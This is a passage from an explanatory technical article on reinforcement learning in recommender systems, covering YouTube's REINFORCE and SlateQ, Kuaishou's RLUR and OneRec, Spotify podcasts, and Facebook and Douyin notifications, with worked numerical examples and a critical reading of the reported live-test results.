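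The team instead trained a second softmax to predict, from the same user state the main policy uses, which video the mixture of old recommenders would show. During training, its errors do not change how the network computes that state, so learning to imitate the old recommenders can't interfere with learning to recommend. It learns from every logged recommendation, including those without a click, because leaving some out would distort its estimate of how often each video appeared. A separate model needed more computation and performed no better.

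Deterministic recommenders are less of a problem when the logged data comes from several of them. If one always shows a certain kind of user video A and another always shows video B, their combined logs resemble those of a single recommender that picks between A and B at random.

Errors in the estimate matter most for rare videos. An error of 0.001 changes the weight by about 1% if the true probability is 0.1, but can double it if the true probability is 0.002.

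### Capping the weights

Rarely recommended videos can distort training even when the estimate is accurate. Suppose the behavior policy recommends a video with probability 0.0005 and the new policy recommends it with probability 0.05, which gives a weight of 100. If one user clicks on this video and then watches for hours, training treats it almost as if a hundred users had done so.

Liu and colleagues at National Taiwan University, Amazon and the Chinese company Meituan explain that when the logs contain few examples for a particular kind of user, the policy can assign far too much probability to one rare item that had a lucky result. They also derive a bound on the error in estimating a policy's value. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks only with the square root of the number of logged events.

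Chen and colleagues limited this problem by capping each weight at a maximum c:

capped weight = min(π/β, c)

The production system capped weights at e³, or about 20, so a weight of 100 would count as 20. This makes training more stable but brings back some of the original bias, because the rare video has only a fifth of the influence that a full correction would give it. With a cap of e⁵, or about 148, the video would keep its full weight. By Liu and colleagues' formula, raising the largest weight from 20 to 148 would require about 55 times as many logged events to keep the same bound.

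The YouTube team also tried rescaling the weights within each batch of data and penalizing the new policy for departing from the old one. Neither improved the results further.

### Recommending several videos at once

The corrected policy in the ten-item simulation puts all its probability on the best item. This is ideal for filling one slot, but YouTube's candidate generator had to nominate many videos. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one video provides little basis for choosing the others.

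Correcting for whole lists instead of single videos would make the weights even less stable. If a list has ten positions, each with a weight of 1.5, the weights multiply to about 58. To address this, Liu and colleagues weight each position separately and add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one.

Chen and colleagues instead simplified the problem by assuming that a user interacts with at most one video from each set, and that the expected return from a video does not depend on which other videos are in the set. Under these assumptions, the policy can still learn about individual videos, but it should now maximize the return from videos that appear anywhere in the set.

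Suppose the recommender draws K videos independently and removes duplicates. A video with probability π is absent from one draw with probability 1 − π, and from all K draws with probability (1 − π)^K. Its chance of appearing in the set is therefore

α = 1 − (1 − π)^K

Training now has to follow the gradient of α instead of the gradient of π. By the chain rule, the two differ by a factor of

dα/dπ = K(1 − π)^(K−1)

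The top-K correction multiplies each update by this factor and keeps the importance weight. The table shows its effect for K = 16.

| Probability π of one draw selecting the video | Chance of appearing in the set | Top-K multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 0.0005 |

A promising video with a probability of 1% gets almost 14 times the usual update. Once its probability reaches 20%, the video is almost certain to appear, so the update falls to about half its usual size, which leaves room for other good videos.

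In a second simulation, the recommender had to choose two of ten items. One had a reward of 10, another had a reward of 9, and the other eight had a reward of 1. The standard correction put almost all its probability on the best item and barely distinguished the second-best item from the rest. The top-K correction kept a substantial probability on both good items. If p and q are their probabilities, the formula balances when 10 × 2(1 − p) = 9 × 2(1 − q), which gives the best item 53% and the second-best 47%.

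Neither assumption is entirely realistic. People may watch several videos from the same home page, and a second report on a news story is usually worth less to someone who has just watched the first. The correction also doesn't reward variety itself, so if the ten best videos were nearly identical, it would divide the probability among them.

### What the live tests found

The team also added some randomness to the recommendations to fill gaps in the logs. The recommender returned a few of the most probable videos and sampled the rest from a larger group with high scores, favoring the more probable ones. Sampling uniformly from the whole catalog could have produced inappropriate recommendations.

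Chen and colleagues tested each part of the system on YouTube users. A successful change could become part of the production system, which then supplied the data for the next test. The results therefore have different baselines, and adding them together would be a mistake.

| Change | Baseline | View time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawing some recommendations | Always showing the most probable videos | No significant change | Not reported |
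| Also training on the resulting exploratory data | Same amount of data without exploration | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Standard importance weights | Training examples weighted only by reward | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction with K = 16 | Standard importance weights | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | Not reported |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | Not reported |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | Not reported |
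| K = 32 | K = 16 | Similar | Not reported |
| Cap of e⁵ | Cap of e³ | −0.52% | Not reported |

The first test suggests that modest random variation did not noticeably reduce viewing. To test whether the exploratory data improved training, the researchers divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. Only the last group received the random variation. One model trained on data from the first two groups and the other on data from the first and third, so both had the same amount of data. The second model's 0.07% gain is small, but only 5% of users generated exploratory data.

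The standard correction nearly tripled the share of nominated videos from outside the old model's most frequent choices, so it reduced the tendency to keep recommending videos just because earlier systems had recommended them often. The effect on users is less clear. Users viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. But total view time did not change significantly, so people may instead have been trying more videos and giving up on them sooner.

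The top-K correction had the opposite effect, and users spent more time on slightly fewer videos. The evidence that it increased view time is fairly convincing, because the later test with K = 1, which is equivalent to the standard correction, reversed most of the gain. The cap test also shows that noisy weights can hurt results in practice, since the looser cap reduced view time even though it was less biased in principle.

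These results come from Google and mainly concern view time over several days, not satisfaction surveys or return visits. Every model used the same reward, so the 0.85% gain shows the benefit of a better way of learning from logs, not of a longer horizon. To isolate the effect of the horizon, YouTube would have needed to compare two otherwise identical recommenders, one counting only the immediate reward and the other counting rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

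### The "addiction machine" description

The system became much better known through The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), a front-page article about Caleb Cain, a young man who became absorbed in far-right videos. The article described REINFORCE as "a kind of long-term addiction machine" that expanded users' tastes to get them to watch many more videos. The reporter, Kevin Roose, had found a little-watched recording of a technical talk and asked experts to help him understand it, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019).

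The speaker was Minmin Chen, the 2019 paper's first author. She called the change YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it had increased views across the site by nearly 1%. She also said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state," and contrasted this with recommending familiar content.

A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning in its recommendations but disputed that this was its most successful change in two years. He said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing the system's bias toward popular content. YouTube officials denied that recommendations steered people toward extreme videos, citing internal tests but declining to share the data.

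The newspaper was right that the system rewarded continued activity. A video that led to several more hours of viewing could earn a higher return than one after which the user left satisfied. But "long-term" is misleading for a return that covers only 4 to 10 hours. The published tests also did not measure addiction, such as whether people felt unable to stop watching.

YouTube's explanation fits the importance weights, which did shift nominations away from the most popular choices. But it leaves out the system's other purpose, which was to increase a return that included later viewing.

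Chen's remark about a "different state" is harder to interpret. If she was using "state" in its technical sense, she may have meant only that people would have a wider viewing history. She may instead have meant that their interests would change.

Cain's case, the article's central one, is also poor evidence about this particular recommender. According to the newspaper, his political transformation was complete by November 2016. If the recommender was YouTube's most successful launch in the two years before February 2019, it probably launched in 2017 or later.

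### Later work at Google

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, extended the same recommender to help people discover new interests. They tried three changes:

- The first rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more items.
- The second multiplies the return when a user engages with an item from a topic that is absent from their history. An unfamiliar item that the user ignores still earns nothing.
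- The third marks such discoveries in the user's history so that the recommender can respond to them.

The researchers tested these methods on a platform with billions of users and linked surprising but relevant recommendations to occasional users becoming regular ones. The second change makes the incentive to broaden people's viewing explicit. But as with the chess videos, it's impossible to tell from the logs whether an interest is new to the user.

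The next year, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) moved to a related family of methods, actor-critic, in *Off-Policy Actor-critic for Recommender Systems*. An actor-critic system has a policy, the actor, and a second model, the critic, which estimates future return. The policy can learn from these estimates instead of relying entirely on noisy logged returns.

Ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no benefit or even a loss, because they miss improvements that take time to develop. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore measured whether exploration increased the range of content that reached an audience, and then connected that growth to users' later experience. In live experiments on a large short-video platform, they pursued long-term value with a bandit rather than a policy that plans over many steps.

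Public sources don't show whether YouTube still uses its 2019 recommender. The spokesman confirmed that YouTube was using reinforcement learning in June 2019, but the later papers on exploration describe their platforms only in general terms. The 2019 paper is therefore good evidence of how YouTube trained one of its candidate generators at the time, but not of how YouTube chooses videos today.

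## Estimating future value: from single sessions to user retention

The REINFORCE recommender on YouTube learned from logged returns. It could use an example only after the 4 to 10 hours had passed, and everything else the user did in those hours added noise. Value-based methods instead train a model to predict the return, and use the prediction in place of rewards the platform has not yet observed. Platforms have used these methods to plan over a few videos, over a session and, in a few cases, over weeks or months.

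### Learning from the next prediction

A Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from recommending item a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. This return has two parts, the reward now and the discounted value of whatever comes next. After each recommendation, the system observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate toward a target:

target = r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

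new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·target

Here a′ is the next recommendation, and the learning rate α determines how far one example moves the estimate. When a neural network makes the predictions, training adjusts its parameters to narrow the gap between Q(s, a) and the target.

Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and the model predicts a return of 8 minutes for both the misleading video A and the honest video B. One user clicks A and another clicks B.

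| | Misleading video A | Honest video B |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 8 | 8 |
| Minutes watched | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted value of the next recommendation | 3 | 10 |
| Target | 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7 | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 |
| New estimate | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6.7 = 7.87 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 14 = 8.6 |

The system can make these updates as soon as it has chosen the next recommendation. If users leave soon after that recommendation, its estimated value falls first, and the estimated value of the video before it falls in later updates.

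SARSA and Q-learning choose a′ differently. SARSA uses the recommendation the system actually made next, so it estimates the value of the existing policy. Q-learning uses the item with the highest predicted value. If some other video had a predicted value of 12 in the next state, Q-learning's target for B would be 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8. Q-learning can therefore give credit to the first lecture in a series even if the old recommenders rarely suggested the second one, provided that the logs contain enough examples to learn the second lecture's value.

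Both algorithms compute their targets partly from predictions, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. Q-learning makes this worse because it uses the highest predicted value among the possible next items, which is often an overestimate. Engineers can reduce these errors by computing targets with a copy of the network that they update only occasionally. Another remedy, double Q-learning, uses one network to choose the best next item and a second to estimate its value.

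### Valuing a whole list: SlateQ

YouTube's home page has far too many possible slates to learn a value for each. SlateQ, the method that Ie and colleagues developed, calculates the value of a slate L from the values of its videos:

Q(s, L) = Σ P(i|s, L) · Q̄(s, i)

P(i|s, L) is the probability that the user picks video i from the slate, and Q̄(s, i) is the expected return if they do. Platforms already have models that predict clicks, so only Q̄ requires reinforcement learning.

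The formula assumes that the user picks at most one video from a slate, and that the reward and the user's next state depend only on the chosen video. The first assumption is realistic on YouTube, because a user who comes back to the page for another video counts as seeing a new slate. The second would fail if a thumbnail made a user curious or annoyed without a click, and Ie and colleagues treat it as a simplification in such cases.

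For example, a slate might have room for two of three videos. The chance that a user clicks a video on the slate is that video's appeal divided by the total appeal of the user's options, including choosing nothing.

| Option | Appeal | Return if chosen | Appeal × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video A | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Honest video B | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| Niche video C | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

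A slate of A and B is worth (18 + 28)/(3 + 2 + 5) = 4.6. A slate of B and C is worth (28 + 10)/(2 + 1 + 5) = 4.75, even though C is less appealing than A, because A would draw clicks away from B. Ranking videos by appeal × return and taking the top two would select A and B, the worse slate. Ie and colleagues showed how to find the best slate exactly, but used this simple ranking on YouTube because it is fast.

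The first test of SlateQ used a simulator in which better videos led to longer sessions. A myopic recommender scored 4.5% higher than random recommendations. SlateQ scored 5.8% higher than random with SARSA and the simple ranking, and 9.7% higher with Q-learning and exact slates. In a smaller test with 1,140 possible slates, learning a separate value for each slate took about six times as long as SlateQ and improved on random recommendations by less than half as much.

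The live test ran on YouTube's home page for three weeks. The production system ranked videos by a combination of predictions, including immediate engagement. In the treatment group, the researchers replaced that term with predicted long-term engagement. They trained the model with SARSA on pairs of consecutive visits to the home page and discounted later engagement by the time elapsed. They counted engagement over a fixed number of days but do not state how many.

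Users in the treatment group had sessions with significantly more engagement time. The researchers plot the increase over the three weeks but don't give an average. The test comes close to the experiment that was missing for YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, because both groups had the same network structure, inputs and other predictions. However, long-term returns are larger numbers than immediate ones, so the new term may have had more weight relative to the rest of the formula, which would be a second difference between the groups. The published outcomes measure only engagement, so they don't show whether people were more satisfied.

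### Planning within a session: RecoMind

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh et al., 2025) reports much larger gains. The Pinterest researchers trained their policy in a simulator rather than directly from logs, and tested the method on what they call a video streaming platform.

The simulator is an existing model, trained on 700 million sessions, that predicts whether a user will watch, save or hide a video, or leave. When the policy recommends a video, the model predicts the user's response, and the simulator adds the video and response to the simulated user's history. The session ends when the model predicts that the user leaves. The reward is the predicted probability of a save, and γ is 0.75, which gives an effective horizon of only four videos.

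This arrangement lets the policy try recommendations without affecting anyone, but the policy can be only as good as the model's predictions, which may be poor for sequences that the old recommender never produced. The researchers limited this risk by starting the Q-network from the existing model's parameters, so that at first it predicted the chance of an immediate save. In a small-scale test, a network that started from random parameters still performed worse than this initial policy after 500,000 training steps.

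In the live test of 40 million users, one group received the videos with the highest Q-values, and the other received those with the highest predicted probability of an immediate save.

| Measure | Change in simulation | Change in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Videos hidden | −2.5% | Not reported |
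| Sessions with at least 10 interactions | Not reported | +4.71% |

The number of saves is the fairest comparison, since both policies were optimized for saves. Saves rose by 3.69% because people watched 8.85% more videos, but saves per video watched fell by about 5% (1.0369/1.0885 ≈ 0.95). A longer horizon should produce some loss of this kind, because the policy trades a little immediate reward for a longer session.

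The 15.81% increase in longer watches is harder to interpret. Ranking by saves alone is probably a weak way to get people to watch for longer, so the increase over a production system that balances several responses might be much smaller. The Q-network had also received additional training in the simulator, so the two groups differed in more than the horizon. To isolate the effect of the horizon, the researchers could have trained a second copy of the network in the same simulator with γ at 0.

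Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in diversity or fairness but give no figures. They do not report return visits, and they leave planning across sessions to future work.

### Rewarding the next visit: RLUR

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes Kuaishou's retention method, RLUR ("Reinforcement Learning for User Retention"), which extends the horizon across visits. Its main signal is the time between one session and the next. If someone closes the app at 10 p.m. and opens it again at 8 a.m., the return time is 10 hours. RLUR trains the policy to shorten these gaps.

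RLUR uses existing models that predict eight responses to each video, including watch time, likes and comments. At every request, its policy sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. An action is therefore eight numbers instead of one choice among millions of videos. RLUR automates the kind of weight tuning that Meta's engineers do through live experiments, and it can choose different weights for different users.

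The policy minimizes the discounted sum of return times, T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …, where T₁ is the gap after the current session. The discount factor, γ = 0.95, applies only between sessions, so the effective horizon is about 20 sessions. If the discount applied at every request, the first of 50 requests in a session would receive only about 8% of the credit for the return time.

#### The actor and the critic

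Because the weights can take any value between 0 and 4, the system can't calculate a Q-value for every action and pick the best. An actor-critic method avoids this problem by using an actor to choose the weights and a critic to estimate the future return times for a given state and set of weights.

The critic learns from logged return times with the same kind of update as in the two-video example. The actor then learns from the critic. If the critic estimates that raising the weight on likes from 1.0 to 1.1 for a user would shorten the next gap by six minutes, training adjusts the actor to give likes a slightly higher weight in that situation.

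#### Delay, noise and bias

A user's return time is known only hours or days after the recommendations, and each session has only one. RLUR therefore adds a second critic that predicts immediate rewards, measured as seconds watched plus the number of interactions such as likes and comments. This critic's reward also includes a bonus for unfamiliar user histories, to encourage exploration. Both critics have a weight of 1 in the actor's objective. Because RLUR optimizes both retention and engagement, its results can't be credited to the retention signal alone.

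The delay also means the policy may have changed considerably by the time an outcome arrives. To keep training stable, the researchers added a term meant to reduce the influence of examples where the new policy differs greatly from the one that produced them.

To reduce noise, RLUR divides each return time by a predicted return time for that session. A model estimates the probability p that the user will return within a cutoff, set so that 60% of return times are shorter. The expected return time is then at least (1 − p) times the cutoff, and RLUR uses this lower bound as the prediction. With a cutoff of 20 hours and a p of 50%, the prediction is 10 hours, so a user who comes back after 15 hours gets a score of 1.5. RLUR caps the score at 3 so that a long absence, such as a two-week holiday, doesn't dominate the training.

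The third problem is bias toward very active users, who return quickly almost regardless of what they see and could dominate training. Kuaishou trains separate policies for users with high and low activity.

#### Results

Cai and colleagues first compared methods in a simulator based on KuaiRand, a public dataset of short-video use. The table includes the cross-entropy method, a standard way to search for good ranking weights by trying many combinations and concentrating on the best ones, and TD3, a general-purpose actor-critic algorithm.

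| Method | Average days until return | Users returning the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Basic RLUR, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Basic RLUR, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

The two basic versions learn only from return times and differ only in γ. When γ is 0, only the next return counts. Counting later returns too shortened the average return time by 2%. The methods for handling delay, noise and bias contributed more, shortening it by another 3.5%. These results depend on how accurately the simulator predicts when people return.

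The live test compared full RLUR with the cross-entropy method. After about 100 days, RLUR's users opened the app 0.45% more often, and there were 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher. The gains in retention and daily users grew slowly for the first 80 days and then much faster, so a three-week test would have missed most of them.

This is better evidence about retention than a session-level test, because the researchers measured return visits directly and for months. It doesn't show how much the longer horizon contributed, since the two groups also had different algorithms and ways of setting the weights. A shorter gap between visits could also reflect greater enjoyment or a stronger habit.

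### Protecting other kinds of feedback

A policy that maximizes watch time might reduce how often people share videos or comment on them. The usual solution is to maximize a sum of all the user's responses, with fixed weights. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, argue that this works poorly at Kuaishou, because every video produces a watch time but a user may watch dozens without commenting. Watch time then dominates the sum. A single value model also has to use the same discount factor for every type of response.

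The researchers instead maximize long-term watch time while keeping shares, downloads and comments each above a minimum. They train a separate critic, with its own discount factor, for each type of response. In a test on data from a short-video platform, separate critics improved learning by 0.191% for watch time and 0.143% for interactions.

Training has two stages. The researchers first train one policy for shares, one for downloads and one for comments. They then train the main policy to increase watch time without moving too far from those three. With only one secondary response, such as sharing, the ideal policy is

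π*(a|s) ∝ π_share(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ)

where A(s, a), the advantage, is how much more future watch time video a brings than the policy would expect on average in that state. A higher λ keeps the main policy closer to the sharing policy.

Suppose the sharing policy recommends video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%. X has a watch-time advantage of 0 and Y has one of 1. With λ at 1, the combined policy recommends X about 60% of the time. With λ at 0.5, watch time counts for more and X's share falls to about 35%.

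This protects sharing only indirectly. The formula keeps the main policy near one that is good at earning shares, but it doesn't include the number of shares, so a platform still has to check whether shares stay above the minimum.

The published offline test used TripAdvisor hotel reviews. The main goal was the customer's overall rating, and the secondary goals were seven specific ratings, such as cleanliness and location. The method scored highest on five of the seven and tied for first on the overall rating. Rating hotels is very different from scrolling through videos, so these results are little evidence of how well the method works on Kuaishou. In live tests by Cai and colleagues, the method improved both watch time and interactions significantly over other methods, and Kuaishou adopted the system. A later version, described in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*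 (2023), also went into full use.

With this method, a platform can pursue one long-term goal while limiting the damage to its other goals. The secondary responses could in principle include survey answers or hidden videos, but the ones Kuaishou chose were all forms of engagement.

### Listening habits over months: Spotify

RLUR has to divide the credit for one return visit among everything the user saw. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) avoid this in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* by following a Spotify user's relationship with each podcast separately. They argue that one recommendation's effect on months of app use is too small to measure, like the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Whether someone keeps listening to a recommended podcast is much easier to observe.

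Their method estimates a recommendation's long-term value in three steps:

1. An existing model predicts how the user will respond to the recommendation in the short term.
2. The system works out how that response would change the user's history with the podcast, such as how recently and how often they have listened.
3. A "stickiness" model predicts how much the user will listen to the podcast over the long term, with and without that change.

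The difference between the two stickiness predictions is what the recommendation adds. Some invented figures show how this changes the ranking.

| Podcast | Chance the user plays it | Extra days of listening over 60 days if they do | Expected extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the user already follows | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A new comedy podcast | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| A new history podcast | 5% | 12 | 0.6 |

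A recommender that predicts immediate plays would rank these podcasts in the order shown, while ranking them by estimated long-term value reverses that order. The two rankings can differ this much because, as Maystre and colleagues found, the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stay with.

The method improves only one part of the app at a time, such as the banner at the top of the home page. Like SARSA, it assumes that the existing policy keeps making all other recommendations. This assumption matters because a first recommendation may be valuable only if the app later reminds the user about the podcast. Offline experiments suggest that focusing on individual podcasts reduces the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method.

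In one live test on Spotify, listening that came from recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days among the affected users. This figure excludes everything people found in other ways, so it does not measure total time on Spotify, and some of the increase may have replaced other listening. A larger experiment also found significant improvements across the app as a whole, so at least some of the new listening was probably additional.

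Of the systems described here, Spotify's has the clearest long horizon. According to Maystre and colleagues, two earlier systems used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation, which correspond to effective horizons of about 2 and 10 recommendations. Still, the Spotify method does not optimize for keeping people subscribed, because its model assumes that recommendations do not affect when a user leaves. It also treats a lasting listening habit as a sign of satisfaction, which is plausible for a podcast someone chooses each week but less certain for one that has become routine.

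### Deciding when to send a notification

Platforms also send notifications to bring people back, and the long-term question is whether a message does enough good to justify the interruption. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), named after Facebook's reinforcement learning software rather than a time horizon, describes how the company approached this question.

Facebook's earlier system predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification or have a meaningful interaction because of it. This overvalued notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway. In the new system, a Q-network estimates the value of sending each candidate notification and the value of dropping it. The reward counts later activity on Facebook and subtracts a penalty for each notification sent.

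The system sends a notification if

sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

The sigmoid function converts the difference between Q(send) and Q(drop) into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. For a person who opens Facebook every evening, Q(send) might be 5.2 and Q(drop) 5.0, which gives a score of 0.55, so the system drops the notification. For an occasional user with values of 3 and 2, the score is 0.73 and the system sends it. The occasional user's total value is lower, but the notification raises it more. Facebook adjusted the threshold automatically to keep the number of notifications close to the previous level.

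Horizon logs each kind of activity separately. When engineers train a model, they choose how to weight each kind in the reward, so they can try different rewards on the same logs. An auditor could use such logs to see how the choice of weights affects the policy.

In the live test, the new policy did no better than the old one at first, but it moved ahead as the engineers retrained it daily on data from its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues attribute the initial result to "extrapolation error", the tendency of a value model to give unrealistic estimates for actions missing from its training data. Once the policy takes those actions, the new data corrects the estimates.

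The researchers report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but give no effect sizes. A similar model for people who manage Facebook pages was trained on several weeks of data. It improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without reducing measures of notification quality, such as click rate. Earlier models that increased activity had also reduced quality somewhat.

A test of a more recent system at Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app in China, gives better evidence of the burden on users. The system, described in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses one model to schedule when it will next consider a notification and another to decide whether to send it. Over 14 days, the number of days on which people used the app rose by 0.28%, while the number of people who revoked permission for notifications fell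 by 1.9%. The previous system planned each person's notifications before the day began, so the two systems differed in much more than their value estimates.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the value estimates in isolation. When the sending model learned from observed returns, its benefit peaked early and then fell to almost nothing. When it learned from targets that included the value of the best next action, as in Q-learning, the benefit grew and lasted. This is probably because observed returns include the effects of poor decisions by the earlier policy. Learning from these targets also reduced the share of people receiving more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3%.

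### Which tests compare horizons

Most of these studies changed the horizon and something else at the same time. The table lists the published live comparisons, and its last column shows outcomes other than time spent, plays and clicks.

| System | Comparison | Does it test a longer horizon? | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlateQ | Long-term or immediate engagement, with the same network and inputs | Yes, fairly directly | None |
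| RecoMind | Predicted saves over several videos or for the next one | Yes, but training also differed | Saves, diversity, fairness |
| RLUR | Retention method or a search for ranking weights | Only in simulation | Return visits, daily users |
| Kuaishou's constrained method | Constrained policy or other methods | No | Interactions such as shares |
| Spotify | Long-term listening or the existing recommender | Yes, along with new models of listening habits | App-level results |
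| Facebook notifications | Q-network or immediate predictions | Yes, but the algorithm and reward also changed | Meaningful interactions |
| Douyin notifications | Decisions during the day or a plan made in advance | No | Revoked permissions |

SlateQ provides the cleanest live evidence that looking further ahead increases engagement. For retention, the cleanest evidence comes from the two basic versions of RLUR, although only in a simulator. Testing user benefit directly would also require asking users in each group how they felt about their time on the service, and none of the main results comes from such a survey. The closest substitute is Douyin's count of revoked permissions, which records users' deliberate decisions to stop the system from contacting them.

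## Reinforcement learning in generative recommenders

Most of the recommenders described so far are one part of a larger system. SlateQ replaced a single term in YouTube's ranking formula, and RLUR set the weights that Kuaishou uses to combine other models' predictions. A generative recommender can replace the whole system with one model that produces the next item's identifier token by token. Engineers can therefore tune it with reinforcement-learning methods developed for chatbots.

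The best-documented example is Kuaishou's OneRec. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) explains that the company's older chain of models spent over half of its serving resources on communication and storage. The stages also worked toward conflicting goals. OneRec replaces the chain with one model, so a single reward can directly shape the final choice.

### Turning a video into three tokens

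OneRec gives every video on Kuaishou a semantic ID, a sequence of three tokens that depends on what the video is about. Kuaishou has billions of videos and constantly receives new ones, so a fixed vocabulary with a separate token for each would be impractical. Similar videos tend to have semantic IDs that start with the same tokens, so the model can apply what it has learned about old videos to new ones.

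To compute the ID, one model turns the video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into an embedding. Training also moves the embeddings of videos that appeal to the same users closer together. Residual quantization then converts the embedding into tokens. It finds the nearest of a set of reference points, subtracts that point, and repeats with the remainder.

Suppose the embedding is a single number, 7.3, and the first set of reference points is 0, 5 and 10. The nearest is 5, the second in the set, which leaves 2.3. In the next set, −2, 0 and 2, the nearest is the third, which leaves 0.3. In the last set, −0.3, 0 and 0.3, the nearest is again the third, so the semantic ID is (2, 3, 3). A similar video whose embedding is 6.9 would get (2, 3, 2), which differs only in the last token.

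The probability of recommending a video is the product of the probabilities of its three tokens. If the model gives the first token a probability of 10%, the second 20% and the third 50%, the video's probability is 1%. To produce many candidates, the model uses beam search, which extends the most probable partial sequences one token at a time.

### Learning from what earlier systems showed

OneRec first trains on logged exposures, meaning videos that Kuaishou showed to users. Given a user's history, it learns to assign a high probability to the three tokens that represent the next video shown. It processes about 18 billion such examples a day.

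This stage mostly teaches OneRec to imitate the older recommenders. OneRec's developers later drop the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play times, which favors videos that people watched for longer. But the model still learns only from videos that some recommender already chose.

### Scoring 512 candidates

Reinforcement learning lets OneRec learn about videos that the old system did not show. For 1% of the users in the training data, the current model generates 512 videos, and a reward model scores each one without the users having to see it.

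The reward model predicts several responses to a video, such as a long view or a like. A final network combines this information into a single number called the P-Score (preference score). Training compares the P-Score with every recorded response, using a weight that engineers choose for each. The loss is smallest when the P-Score equals the weighted average of the response probabilities. For example, if a long view has a probability of 40% and a weight of 1, and a like has a probability of 4% and a weight of 3, the best P-Score is (0.40 + 0.12)/4 = 0.13.

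The OneRec team presents the P-Score as a personalized alternative to a fixed weighted sum. If the weights are the same for everyone, as in the published formula, a perfectly trained P-Score would rank videos in the same order as that sum, so any advantage must come from how well the network learns in practice.

#### Advantages within a group

OneRec's training method is a version of GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which became popular for training chatbots to reason. It compares each candidate with the other candidates for the same user:

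advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows a group of four instead of 512. The mean reward is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.19.

| Video | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | +0.30 | +1.60 |

Training makes video 4 more probable and videos 1 and 2 less probable. Unlike YouTube's version of REINFORCE, GRPO directly lowers the probability of videos with below-average rewards. It also needs no critic, because the group mean is an estimate of the expected reward for that user.

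#### Early clipping

The candidates come from a slightly older version of the model than the one in training. GRPO corrects for this with importance weights. When a video has a positive advantage, GRPO stops increasing the video's probability once its weight exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number.

The usual formula sets no upper limit on the weight of a video with a negative advantage. If the video's probability has risen from 0.1% to 1%, the weight is 10, so the push to lower its probability is ten times as strong. A few such videos can destabilize training. OneRec's early clipping limits the weight to 1 + ε + δ, with δ set to 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the weight falls from 10 to 1.3, and the model still learns from the video.

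Because OneRec generates its own candidates, it mostly avoids the mismatch between old and new policies that complicated training at YouTube. But it depends on a reward model that was trained on users' responses to videos they had seen and must also score videos unlike those.

### Identifiers that match no video

With 8,192 possible tokens in each position, OneRec can produce about 550 billion semantic IDs. Even with five billion videos on Kuaishou, fewer than one in a hundred of these IDs would belong to a video.

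Pre-training teaches the model to produce mostly valid IDs, but after reinforcement learning, more than half of the IDs matched no video. The team attributes this to a "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of a poor candidate, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely, and the probabilities of many other valid tokens fall until they are barely higher than those of invalid ones.

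To solve this, the team added a second reward, for format. In the published experiment, the team took 5 of 128 generated IDs, gave the valid ones an advantage of 1, and ignored the invalid ones, because penalizing them could cause more squeezing. When the team chose the five most probable IDs, the model soon made those valid, but the share of valid IDs among the rest rose and then fell. Choosing five at random raised the overall share of valid IDs to 95%. The format reward also increased the time users spent in the app by 0.13%.

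### OneRec's live test

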